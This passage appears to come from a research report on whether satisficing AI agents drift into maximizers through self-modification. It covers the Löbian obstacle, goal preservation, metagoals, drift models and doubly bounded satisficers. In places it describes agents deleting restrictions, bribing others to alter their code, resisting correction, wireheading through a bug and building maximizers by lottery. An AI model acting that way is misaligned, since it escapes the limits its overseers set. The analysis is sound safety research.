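Requiring an agent to prove that a successor is good before building it seems to remove the need to list bad successors. But this requirement leads to a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle in their work on tiling agents.

Suppose an agent may activate a successor x only if the agent can prove, in a formal system T, that x is safe, meaning that neither x nor any of its descendants will ever be a maximizer. Suppose also that x will follow the same rule when it builds its own successors.

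1. To prove that x is safe, the agent must show that every successor y that x activates will be safe.
2. The agent knows that x will activate y only after finding a proof in T that y is safe.
3. The agent therefore needs to establish in T that if T proves y is safe, then y is safe.

The third step requires the agent to trust the system it already uses. By Löb's theorem, however, a system like T, which can express basic arithmetic, can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every statement, it could do so for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. The agent has no proof that y is safe, because nobody has designed y yet, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

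The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₅ can trust a successor using T₄, which can trust one using T₃. After five generations the successor uses T₀, and it cannot approve another agent that uses T₀. Each generation can prove less than the one before, but self-improvement requires successors that can prove more.

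Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. They left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions, and a satisficer that compares expected utilities is an agent of this kind. Soares's result for meliorizers doesn't remove the difficulty either, because it requires the agent to prove that its successor's proof system is sound.

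An agent could avoid the obstacle by building only exact copies of itself. It can check a copy by comparing the two programs line by line, without trusting anyone's proofs, and if every copy does the same, all its descendants will be copies too. But then it could never improve. Proofs also don't protect against a flawed definition. If the formal definition of "maximizer" leaves out some dangerous successor, the agent can correctly prove that the successor meets the definition of "safe" and build it.

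### Would the agent keep the restriction?

A restriction that the agent can remove lasts only if the agent has a reason to keep it. Omohundro's argument for goal preservation seems to give it one. An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if its future versions pursue the same goal, so the agent will want to keep that goal.

Everitt and colleagues worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Its choices depend on how it values the future.

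A "hedonistic" agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time, so its best plan is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the highest score. In one example, an AI told to win at chess finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if its policy could not change. It is indifferent to modifications and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and also predicts how its modified self will behave. It would leave the chess bug alone because a permanently satisfied version of itself would win fewer games.

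The reassuring theorem applies only to the realistic agent, and only under several conditions. The agent's beliefs and utility function must not depend on the modifications themselves, so a modification matters only through the behavior it leads to. The agent must know which modifications its actions will cause. Its initial policy must also be optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected utility, taking the effects of modification into account. Under these conditions, the actions of every later policy are exactly as good as those of the first, judged by the original utility function, however the agent breaks ties. But the theorem covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with the information it receives.

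A satisficer does not meet the proof's optimality condition. The proof shows that a worse future policy has strictly lower expected utility, so an optimal agent will not choose it. A satisficer, however, may choose it whenever the result still reaches the threshold θ.

Even if the theorem applied, it would be little help, because it preserves good performance by the utility function U, and a threshold rule usually reduces that performance. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a realistic agent may turn itself into one that does not explore, because exploration is needed for learning but typically lowers expected utility. By the same reasoning, an agent that judged changes by U alone would have reason to drop its threshold rule. It would also have reason to drop an outside restriction on its options, since removing options can never improve the best one available and may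 make it worse.

A designer could put the restriction inside the utility function by penalizing forbidden changes. Everitt and colleagues consider this unnecessary for their agents, and warn that it may be hard to allow only useful modifications, such as faster computation. The penalty is more attractive for a satisficer, because the theorem offers no substitute. But a satisficer may still accept a small chance of incurring the penalty. Suppose θ is 9, the agent's current plan is worth 9.6, and creating a maximizer carries a penalty of 100. If deleting the restriction adds a 0.5 percent chance of creating one and changes nothing else, the plan is still worth 9.1, so the agent may delete the restriction.

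This tolerance can help when designers give an agent the wrong utility function. A realistic agent will resist correction. A satisficer may accept a correction that still leaves it above θ, although the threshold rule doesn't require it to.

### The timing problem

Philosophers also dispute whether rational agents have to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality, but an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take suitable means to a goal it has. It pursues the goal until the change, and after that it no longer has the goal.

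A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapted an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. On the paper's account, she isn't irrational on the first day, when she paints, or on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep the goal to finish painting it.

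Southan and colleagues had anticipated this reply, which they call the delay objection. They hold that it is normally means-irrational for agents to deprive themselves of means they will need, except when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when the failure occurs. The critic answered that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the agent ever fails at a goal it still has.

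The dispute resembles an older one about what rationality requires of someone who has an end but does not intend the means they believe necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that, on the "wide-scope" view, the person can become coherent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. One objection is that these responses do not seem equally rational, since dropping an inconvenient belief looks worse than intending the means.

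Other readers thought the paper must be about a shortsighted agent, because an agent that wants to maximize the paperclips it makes over its lifetime, and judges the future by that goal, will not start wanting cakes instead. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on any particular utility function and that he was not predicting that AIs will change their goals. Preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, but in his view abandoning it isn't irrational. His view is compatible with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which describes what agents that value the future in a certain way will do, not what rationality requires of every agent. One reader argued that people will probably build AIs that value the future in this way, partly because humans and current AIs seem to do so. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it relies on more assumptions than the original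 thesis, which is supposed to cover even very alien minds.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, takes an intermediate position. He finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent toward preserving its desires, even if those desires are selected at random. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence establishes it in the strong form that arguments for catastrophe need. A mere bias toward keeping goals would also be a weak defense against drift, because a single lapse could be permanent.

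The critics of the timing problem could be right, though, without making the threshold rule any safer for satisficers. They argue that Marian must keep her goal because the wall will otherwise stay unpainted. But she does not need to remain a satisficer to finish the wall, and she would be at least as likely to finish it if she became a maximizer.

The dispute matters more if the restriction is part of the goal. One reader described an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It plans to gather materials first and then make the paperclips. If killing would not help it make more paperclips in the second step, it can drop the condition during the first step without making its two-step plan any worse. A ban on building maximizers is similar, because the agent often has no occasion to build one. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead could remove the ban at such a time and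 see no loss.

### Goal stability through metagoals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that fixed parts or guardrails will hold in systems at or above the human level, because a system's adaptable parts will often find ways around the limits set by its fixed parts. The system can also ask, bribe or negotiate with people and other AIs to change what it cannot change itself. Having other AIs watch over it helps only if they have suitable motives. These are serious objections to protecting a decision procedure only by putting it out of the agent's reach. Sally might be unable to edit her own code but able to offer a stagehand some of her winnings to do it.

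Goertzel proposes building the protection into the system's motives through metagoals, which are goals about how its goals should change. A goal-stability metagoal guides the system toward a state in which its main goals stay roughly the same through later modifications. A metagoal of moderated evolution lets the goals change only gradually. This metagoal is fixed in the simplest version, but in more flexible versions it can evolve too, as can the measure of what counts as gradual.

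The mathematics concerns fixed points. Let F be the process that turns one version of the system into the next, so that a fixed point is a version that F leaves unchanged. If F always brings two different versions closer together, so that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) for some c below 1,

where d measures the distance between versions, then the contraction mapping theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision converges on it from any starting point. With c = 0.9, for example, at most about 35 percent of the original distance from the fixed point remains after ten revisions. Goertzel applies this idea to probability distributions over the system's states. For moderated evolution he also uses Schauder's theorem, which has weaker conditions but provides no general method for finding the fixed point, so the system has to search for an approximate one.

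A metagoal gives the agent a motive to keep its protection, which an outside ban does not. But Goertzel only sketches the proofs and does not expect a fully general solution or an absolute guarantee. The metagoals also concern what the system wants, but a satisficer can become a maximizer without wanting anything different. Goertzel says the approach could preserve other properties, so a designer might try to apply it to the threshold rule.

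Convergence alone would not keep the agent a satisficer. Suppose its best option is always worth 10, its threshold starts at 9, and each revision moves the threshold a tenth of the way toward 10. This process meets the theorem's condition with c = 0.9, and each change is smaller than the last. After ten revisions the threshold is about 9.65. It converges to 10, the only fixed point, where the agent accepts only the best option.

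## Satisficing about one's own decision rule

A satisficer is content with acts that are good enough. If it were also content with a good-enough decision rule, it would have no need to look for a better one. This would be satisficing at the meta-level, where the agent chooses among decision rules or whole policies instead of single acts. It looks like a natural defense against drift because it extends a disposition the agent already has, whereas a ban or a penalty adds something new.

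A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* asked why a satisficer would not simply remain one. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold, while staying a satisficer might not. If staying a satisficer always met the threshold, the agent would be content to remain one and would never get anything done.

That answer treats staying a satisficer as an act the agent could perform instead of making paperclips. But a decision rule is valuable because of the acts it leads to. An agent that keeps its rule because it expects the rule to produce enough paperclips still has to make the paperclips.

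### Two ways to be content with a rule

Let V(R) be the expected utility of following decision rule R from now on, and let τ be the level at which a rule counts as good enough. An agent could use τ in either of these ways:

- **Keep:** keep the present rule as long as its V is at least τ, and look for another only when it falls short.
- **Adopt any:** adopt any rule whose V is at least τ.

Suppose the threshold τ is 9, the agent's present rule is worth 9.5 and maximizing is worth 10. Under "keep", the agent must keep its present rule. Under "adopt any", it may keep that rule or become a maximizer, so the choice between rules has the same gap as the original threshold rule. Only "keep" gives the agent a reason to stay as it is, because it makes the status quo the default when choosing rules. That default is a separate assumption from being content with good enough, which only determines when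 the default applies.

A discussion under Armstrong's post was about this difference. One commenter compared a guaranteed 20 paperclips with a gamble that offers a 90 percent chance of an enormous number and a 10 percent chance of none. Both options satisfy an agent with a threshold of 9. The commenter thought the agent should "want to want" the guaranteed 20, because only that option ensures that it will stay satisfied, and that it should therefore not want to become a maximizer. Someone replied that a satisficer has no motive to keep satisficing, only to choose an act that passes the test now. This person had tried to design an agent that aims to stay satisfied in the future, but couldn't get it to work.

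The "keep" instruction must also apply to itself. If the agent can replace it separately, the agent could first switch to "adopt any", which may also be good enough, and then become a maximizer. To prevent this, the agent must keep its whole procedure, including the "keep" instruction, as long as the whole procedure is worth at least τ.

If rules have their own threshold, τ, a designer can set it below θ, the threshold for other choices. At her original threshold of 9, a status-quo default no longer applies to Sally on the game show, because she expects less than 9 from her present rule. But if her threshold for rules is 8, she must keep that rule. The drawback is that she will also tolerate a rule that serves her rather badly. The lower threshold also protects only her own rule, unless "keep" covers the rules of the agents she builds.

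### Why the changes go one way

Suppose the best available rule is worth M, and the satisficer's threshold τ is no higher than M. The best rule then passes the satisficer's test. A satisficing rule worth at least τ but less than M also passes, but it fails a maximizer's test, which only the best rule can pass.

At a threshold of 8.5, Sally may either remain a satisficer or become a maximizer, but only the first choice is easy to undo. If she becomes a maximizer and later considers changing back before another show, she will refuse, because changing back would get her half a paperclip less on average.

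The asymmetry disappears when the two rules are worth the same. It can reverse when thinking takes a lot of time or other resources, because a simple satisficing procedure may then be worth more than an exhaustive search. A maximizer would adopt such a procedure, but only while it remained the best one.

### A simple model of drift

The following model is this report's own. An agent that follows "adopt any" reviews its decision rule from time to time and picks at random among the rules that pass. At each review it has a probability p of picking maximizing, and maximizers never change back. The chance that it is still a satisficer after n reviews is

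(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Reviews | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Conversion takes 1/p reviews on average, so making p ten times smaller keeps the agent a satisficer about ten times as long. Reviewing less often also delays the drift, but neither change stops it.

Several things would break the model:

- **The reviews may not be independent.** An agent that always breaks ties in the same way will reach the same answer each time until its circumstances change. If it doesn't convert at the first review, it may never do so.
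- **p may fall.** If p starts at 0.01 and halves after every review, the chance that the agent ever converts is only about 2 percent. Under "keep", p is zero while the present rule is good enough.
- **p may rise.** Suppose ten rules pass and one of them is maximizing, so that p is 0.1. If the agent moves to a satisficing rule with a stricter τ, which only two rules can pass, p becomes 0.5.
- **Maximizers may change back.** If they do so with a probability of 0.001 per review and p is 0.01, the agent will be a satisficer about 9 percent of the time in the long run.
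- **There may be many agents.** A hundred copies that each review their rule once are as likely to produce at least one maximizer as a single agent is to convert within a hundred reviews.

The numbers are therefore only an illustration. If maximizers never go back to satisficing, nearly every agent that keeps reviewing its rule will eventually become a maximizer, however small the fixed chance of conversion at each review.

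### The game show with whole policies

Sally's difficulty came from choosing one act at a time. If she chooses a whole policy before the toss, she can plan to refuse the 9 paperclips and collect the 10. The plan is worth 9 and doesn't require her to rewrite herself.

Sally also has to carry out her plan. Once she has won the toss, 9 paperclips are good enough again, and a satisficer who made a new choice at that point might take them. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a satisficer using updateless decision theory already chooses whole strategies. Such an agent picks a policy from the standpoint it had before learning anything, then follows it. Another reader thought Sally would see no need to modify herself, because she would recognize from the start that the show was worth 9 and be content with that, but the show is worth 9 only if she will refuse the first offer.

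Armstrong accepted that choosing policies removes the need for a rewrite, but he concluded that an agent that chooses policies already behaves like a maximizer in many situations. When only the best policy is good enough, the agent must do exactly what a maximizer would. A commenter replied that such an agent is still closer to a satisficer than to a pure maximizer, because its original tie-breaking rule applies whenever several policies are good enough.

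The right reading depends on how close Sally's threshold is to the most she can expect. With a top prize of 10, any chance of taking the 9 puts her policy below her threshold. She has to behave like a maximizer, as Armstrong said, but only because her threshold equals the most she can expect. With a top prize of 12, her policy is worth 8.5 + 1.5r, where r is the probability that she refuses the 9 after winning the toss. The policy meets her threshold if r is at least one third, so she can take the 9 up to two thirds of the time after winning, while a maximizer would never take it.

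Tie-breaking is also more useful when Sally chooses between policies. A default that favors the unmodified agent didn't help her when she chose single acts. But the plan to refuse and the plan to rewrite herself are both worth 9, so the default now selects the plan to refuse. If rewriting herself lowers the value of that plan at all, only the plan to refuse passes.

Policy-level choice alone doesn't forbid her from becoming a maximizer, though. It also assumes that she can work out her policy in advance.

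### Is good enough ever a reason?

An agent that reflects on its decision rule might ask whether it has a good reason to keep satisficing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone does. Michael Slote's best-known example is a house seller who accepts the first satisfactory offer, even though she would lose nothing and take no risk by waiting a few days for a higher one. Slote thinks this can be rational, because the seller may be moderate in what she wants.

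Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, considers a seller who receives two satisfactory offers at once, one of $200,000 and one of $210,000, and prefers the larger. The seller can't justify taking the smaller offer by saying it is satisfactory, because the larger one is satisfactory too. Whatever makes the larger offer better is also a reason to choose it. Schmidtz credits this point to Philip Pettit (1984).

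The objection also applies to decision rules. If remaining a satisficer and becoming a maximizer are both good enough, being good enough can't be the agent's reason to remain a satisficer. Pettit and Schmidtz go further than Armstrong. The threshold rule only permits the better option, but they hold that a rational agent should take an option it recognizes as clearly better.

Slote's example is also less persuasive than it seems. Schmidtz suspects that people approve of the seller because turning down a good offer is risky in real life, whatever the example stipulates. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, adds that a seller with no use for more money could still accept more and give it to charity.

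### Satisficing for the sake of something else

Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational, but only as a means. He distinguishes the best result in one part of life (a local optimum) from the best result for life as a whole (a global optimum). Someone looking for a house may stop at the first satisfactory one because more searching would take time from other things. Looking for the best toothpaste would also waste time, as would even calculating the best moment to stop looking.

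Schmidtz denies that satisficing is just optimizing under another name. An optimizer who accounts for the time, effort and money spent searching stops when further search is no longer worth them, whereas a satisficer stops because the current option is good enough, and doesn't need to know the chance of finding a better one. The two can choose the same house for different reasons. But he says people should follow the satisficer's stopping rule because it helps make life as a whole go as well as possible. In his view, satisficing can have only instrumental value.

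An agent that satisfices for this reason will stop satisficing when the reason no longer holds. Suppose its present rule is worth 9.5, and a search uses up 0.2 in value and has a 10 percent chance of finding a rule worth 10. The search would gain 0.05 on average, which is less than it uses up, so a global optimizer keeps its rule. If the agent becomes more capable and the search uses up only 0.01, it should search. An agent that follows "keep" with a τ of 9 would keep its rule in both cases.

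Schmidtz's house hunter is flexible in this way. If she is surprised to find a satisfactory house within five minutes, she may decide that her standards were too low and raise them, or she may look for another day or two and take the best house she has seen. This flexibility makes sense for a person buying a house, but it would give an AI that people want to remain a satisficer a way to drift toward maximizing.

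One of his arguments does support staying put. Someone who moves house every month keeps going through the trouble of moving and never enjoys the benefits. Changing to something better is worthwhile only if a period of stability follows, which requires a disposition to be content for a while. An agent that constantly revised its decision rule would have the same problem, so it has a reason to review the rule less often. But this is a weak argument against becoming a maximizer, because the agent may make that change once and benefit from it ever after.

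There are also cases in which nobody can maximize. Schmidtz borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal person owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that waiting another day is always better. No day is best, but never drinking the wine would be worse than drinking it on some arbitrary day. If an agent could improve its decision rule without limit, it would likewise have no best rule and would have to settle for one that could still be improved. This doesn't give it a reason to settle for its present rule, since a slightly better one would always be available.

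### Satisficing for its own sake

Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, argues that the two sides of this debate often talk past each other because there are two ways to choose less than the best. Mary illustrates the first way, which Tucker calls motivated submaximization. She wants as much of some good as she can get, but gives up the better option because of a separate consideration, such as someone's rights. Suzy illustrates the second. She doesn't particularly want as much as she can get. She aims at a good-enough amount purely for its own sake, and takes an option because it achieves that aim. Only Suzy is a satisficer in Tucker's sense, which is narrower than the sense used elsewhere in this report.

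By this standard, few supposed defenders of satisficing actually defend it. Tucker places even Slote closer to the other camp, because Slote's moderate person always has a reason to choose the best option, and not needing more is a separate reason that outweighs it.

Several defenses against drift also resemble Mary's case more than Suzy's. In these defenses, an impact penalty or a restricted set of options holds the agent back, rather than contentment.

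Tucker then defends Suzy against Pettit's kind of objection, which he divides into two premises:

1. If one option is better than another that is good enough, we have some reason to choose the better one.
2. If we have a reason to choose the better option, we may choose the other only if some separate consideration counts against the better one.

Tucker accepts the first and rejects the second. He argues that some reasons can justify a choice without requiring it. On his view, the fact that an option is better always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only when the alternative is not good enough. Someone choosing between a life with 9 million units of well-being and one with 9 million and one may therefore take either, because the 9 million units that both lives contain are enough to justify either choice. Tucker calls the outcome a stalemate, with no good argument yet for or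 against satisficing in his sense.

Even if Tucker is entirely right, the problem of drift is unsolved. His account would show that an agent may rationally stay a satisficer, but the agent would still be justified in becoming a maximizer. Suzy's aim doesn't rule that out either, since she aims at a good-enough amount or more, which a maximizer would also achieve.

### Maximizing in disguise

A designer could try to give the agent a further reason to stay a satisficer. Schmidtz allows that someone with two satisfactory options may choose the more moderate one because they prefer moderation. But *We Are Optimizers*, which reviews the case for satisficing, argues that any such reason turns the satisficer into an optimizer. If moderation makes the lesser option worth choosing, it must have some value. If that value is too small to make up the difference between the two options, the agent needs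 another reason as well. If it is large enough, the supposedly lesser option is at least as good as the other.

The paper illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan, who was content to stay on the Italian Riviera although she would have been happier in Rome. Suppose she has seven days left, each worth 10 on the Riviera or 12 in Rome, and the journey takes one day and involves a hassle that subtracts 2. Staying is worth 7 × 10 = 70, and going is worth 6 × 12 − 2 = 70, so what looked like satisficing may have been optimizing. If the hassle were slightly smaller, going would be better, so her choice alone doesn't show how she made it.

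A disguised maximizer stays a satisficer only while its extra reason to stay one outweighs the gain from converting to a maximizer. Suppose an agent values staying at 9.5 and converting at 10, and a designer adds a preference for moderation worth 0.6. Staying is now worth 10.1, so the agent stays a satisficer. If a new opportunity raises the value of converting to 11, the agent converts. A penalty of 0.6 on converting would have the same effect and would fail in the same way.

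"Keep" is not a disguise of this kind, because it doesn't assign any value to staying. The paper also objects that without such a value, choosing the good-enough option is a brute fact and not obviously rational. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to show that satisficing is rational, but less serious for a designer, who needs the agent to follow the instruction and doesn't need to justify it. The objection becomes a practical problem only if the agent drops any part of its procedure that it can't find a reason for.

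### Deciding how to decide

An agent that chooses its decision rule needs some way of choosing it. Thorstad describes the resulting regress with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The basic problem is to choose an amount, but the person can also choose a method for working it out, a way of choosing that method, and so on without end.

The social theorist Jon Elster proposed satisficing as the way out. At some level the person stops deliberating, acts, and accepts the result as good enough. Thorstad doesn't see how this helps, because people have no guarantee that acting without further thought will turn out well enough. Satisficing by itself also doesn't remove the need for further thought. A satisficer has to set an aspiration level, decide in what order to consider the options, and adjust the level as evidence comes in, and could deliberate about each of these.

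His own solution is to assess each level separately. Suppose someone looking for a hotel room near her conference sets a limit of five miles. She passes up an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. The booking was irrational, since a better room was available. But satisficing may have been a rational way to choose a room, if no other method had a higher expected utility after accounting for the effort of using it. The levels also do not have to go on forever, because real agents can deliberate at only the first few, and at a very high level the best option may be to do nothing.

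A designer can end the regress for an AI by fixing both τ and the instruction to keep the present rule, so that the agent has nothing to decide at the next level up. The agent must still judge whether its rule is good enough, and it can judge wrongly. Thorstad's standard would not keep it a satisficer either. He thinks the right procedure at each level is the best one, so an agent that applied his standard to its own procedures would satisfice only where satisficing was the best procedure, as Schmidtz's global optimizer does.

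### How tolerated errors can grow

A tolerant agent can drift toward maximizing, but it can also become steadily worse at pursuing its goal, as in the model by Tětek and colleagues. Each choice in their model includes the policy the agent will use at the next step. They call the agent an ε-optimizer if the expected value of its choice is within ε of the best available. A satisficer is therefore an ε-optimizer, with ε equal to the gap between the best expected value and the satisficer's threshold θ.

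Their bound on the loss follows from discounting. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of δ that begins at step t is only γ^(t−1) × δ when valued at the first step. The first version of the agent tolerates any loss up to ε, so the later loss can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), or all the remaining value if that is less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a perfect future is worth 10, and a satisficer has a threshold of 9. It considers a chain of successors that perform perfectly for 22 steps and earn nothing afterward. At the start, the chain is worth 10 × (1 − 0.9²²), or about 9.02, so the satisficer may approve it, even though from step 23 the agent will be useless to anyone who still cares about the goal. Tětek and colleagues use a chain of this kind to show that their bound is nearly exact.

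If an agent's only fault is mistaken knowledge, its loss is bounded. When γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.2 of a possible 10 from an error of 0.01 in its utility function, and at most about 1.65 from an error of 0.01 in its beliefs. Such an agent never approves a successor that it expects to do worse. When ε is zero, the bound reduces to a slightly corrected version of the theorem by Everitt and colleagues. The original theorem claimed that the result always holds, but it holds only with probability 1.

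How much the deterioration matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people discount later rewards as much as the agent does, it never loses more than ε by their standards. If a designer added discounting only because planning far ahead is too difficult, the later losses count at their full, undiscounted size.

"Keep" would prevent the slide in the example. At step 2, the rest of the chain is worth about 8.91, so a successor that still used the threshold of 9 would reject it and choose something better. The loss grows only if later versions lower or drop the threshold. This agrees with the theorem that an agent that is still an ε-optimizer at some later point is within ε of the best it could do from there.

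Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model, this knowledge might not help, because the same errors could affect the agent's reasoning about them.

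## Aiming for a range instead of a minimum

A satisficer's test sets a minimum but no maximum, so the best option passes whenever any option does. A designer can change this by adding an upper limit. Let q and r be two levels of expected utility, with q below r. The agent may take an option a only if

q ≤ E[U | a] ≤ r.

Armstrong calls an agent with this rule a doubly bounded satisficer. The lower limit q plays the same role as the threshold θ, while the upper limit r rules out options with expected utility above it. The rule therefore forbids the agent from becoming a U-maximizer whenever that would raise expected utility above r.

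Suppose the top prize on Sally's game show is 12 paperclips and her range is 9 to 9.5. Becoming a maximizer is worth 10, which is above her range, so she can't choose it. To reach 9, she still has to refuse the 9 paperclips at least a third of the time after winning the toss, but to stay within 9.5, she can now refuse them at most two thirds of the time.

The upper limit works only if it is lower than what a maximizer would achieve. With a top prize of 10, becoming a maximizer is worth 9, which is in Sally's range, so the upper limit doesn't rule it out. A penalty on self-modification can also defeat the upper limit. With a top prize of 12, a penalty of 0.7 lowers the value of becoming a maximizer from 10 to 9.3, which brings it into her range. A 7 percent risk that the rewrite leaves her with nothing would do the same.

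### Why a minimum always permits maximizing

Armstrong's *Agents that don’t become maximisers* explains the difference by applying a function g to expected utility, E(U). A satisficer in effect maximizes g(E(U)), where g is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Because g never falls as expected utility rises, the plan a maximizer prefers scores at least as high on g as any alternative, so a satisficer may always make the maximizer's choice.

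A doubly bounded satisficer maximizes f(E(U)), where f is 1 when the expected utility E(U) is within the target range and 0 otherwise. Because f rises and then falls, a plan with higher expected utility can have a lower f. Armstrong claims that agents whose f is neither wholly increasing nor wholly decreasing generally seem not to turn themselves into maximizers.

It matters whether the agent applies f before or after taking the expectation. An agent that maximized E(f(U)) would be an ordinary maximizer with f(U) as its utility function. If f is 1 for 9 to 11 paperclips and 0 otherwise, this agent would maximize the probability that the count was in that range, so it would keep counting like the bounded maximizer. An agent that maximizes f(E(U)) needs only an average in the range, so it would be satisfied with a coin toss between 0 and 20 paperclips.

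### A target that no ranking matches

In Armstrong's main example, an agent has three actions, which set U to 0, 5 and 10. It aims for an expected utility strictly between 4 and 6. One action becomes unavailable at random, and the agent chooses between the remaining two. A plan specifies a choice for each of the three possible pairs, so the agent has eight possible plans.

| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected utility | Ranking, best first |
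|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 0, 10, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 | 5, 0, 10 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | None |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | None |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 10, 0, 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 | 5, 10, 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 | 10, 5, 0 |

Only the two plans worth 5 meet the target, and both are cyclic. One is to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. An agent that chose by ranking the three actions would follow one of the other six plans and miss the target.

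Tossing a coin between the two remaining actions is also worth 5, so the agent may do that. An expected utility maximizer would accept a coin toss in every pair only if it were indifferent between all three actions. It would then accept all eight plans, including the one worth 8.33, which the target excludes. So no assignment of utilities to the actions yields the same set of acceptable plans.

### Reasons to self-modify anyway

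The agent in this example doesn't need to change itself. It can wait to see which action disappears, take 5 whenever 5 is available, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between 0 and 10. The expected value is then 5 in each case.

Armstrong points out that this depends on the numbers. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, the two circular plans are still worth 5 and are still the only ones of the eight that meet the target. But if 11 disappears, the agent has only 0 and 4 left. No mixture of these is strictly between 4 and 6, so nothing is acceptable and the agent has no reason to follow its plan. If it tosses a coin, this case is worth 2. Even if it gets 5 in each of the other cases, its expected utility at the start is (2 + 5 + 5)/3 = 4, just outside the target. An agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite itself in advance as one that will carry out an acceptable plan.

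Sally has the same problem with her range of 9 to 9.5. If she still applies the range after winning the toss, she can refuse the 9 paperclips at most one time in six, because refusing more often would be worth more than 9.5. The show is then worth at most (8 + 9.5)/2 = 8.75, which is below her range. So she again has a reason to rewrite herself before the toss, this time as an agent that refuses about half the time.

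In the comments on his post, Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected such an agent to turn into something else very quickly. The upper limit can keep the agent from becoming a U-maximizer, but the agent may still stop being a doubly bounded satisficer.

A target range can also give an agent a reason to avoid information. Armstrong describes an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. If a videotape would show whether the claim is true, the agent should not watch it. If its belief is 0.3, it could ask an unreliable person to watch the tape and describe it vaguely, which might give it a 20 percent chance of ending up in the range. It can't expect to raise its belief on average, so a 20 percent chance of rising to 0.5 has to be balanced by an 80 percent chance of falling to 0.25. But it can choose the sources most likely to move its belief into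 the range.

One reader worried that the agent would go further and make itself trust a biased news source. Armstrong answered that the agent has to judge that change before the bias takes effect, so it would foresee how its biased self would behave. Another reader thought an agent that had reached its target might shut itself down to avoid learning anything that would move it off target, and wondered whether this was a fault or a useful limit.

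### Extreme plans inside the range

The main failure Armstrong concedes is that the agent can mix an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. Suppose building a maximizer is worth 1,000, doing nothing is worth 0, and the range is 9 to 11. A 1 percent chance of building the maximizer has an expected value of 10, so the rule permits it. That small chance adds up if the agent handles many tasks this way. The agent would have to build a more productive maximizer with a lower probability. If the maximizer were worth a million, the chance could be only about 1 in 100,000.

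One reader suggested giving the variance a permitted range too. Even a loose limit would exclude the 1 percent lottery, which has a standard deviation of about 100 paperclips. But a plan can be inefficient without involving chance. The agent could build a maximizer that takes over the world and then makes exactly ten paperclips, which gives the right average with no variance.

The agent can also maximize a different function. Let U′ be 1 if the number of paperclips is between 9 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A successful U′-maximizer will almost certainly make between 9 and 11 paperclips, so the original agent may turn itself into one. One reader pointed out that the agent could then gather resources without end to make success slightly more certain, much like the AI with the pink car. Armstrong agreed that the design allows this but said it doesn't require it, since a 90 percent chance of success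 already meets a target of 0.8 to 1. He concluded that the design was not really any better than a satisficer. That is slightly harsh, because the design does exclude a plain U-maximizer when the upper limit is in the right place. But the range limits only paperclips, so it would still allow an agent that makes ten paperclips and then maximizes cream cheese.

### Passing a target from state to state

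Sally's difficulty came from applying the same range again after the toss, although the toss had changed what she could expect. SatisfIA, an ongoing research project on agents that do not maximize, developed an algorithm that updates the target instead. The project's researchers worry that nobody may be able to write an objective function that is safe to maximize, so they give their agents goals as constraints, called aspirations.

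In the simplest version, the aspiration is a single number that the expected total of some quantity should equal. The quantity need not be something that people want more of, and could be the temperature of the planet. For every state of the world, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, and does the same for each action it could take there. It then repeats these steps:

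1. It gives each action a target of its own. This equals the current target if the action can achieve that, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can achieve.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current target and another whose target is no lower.
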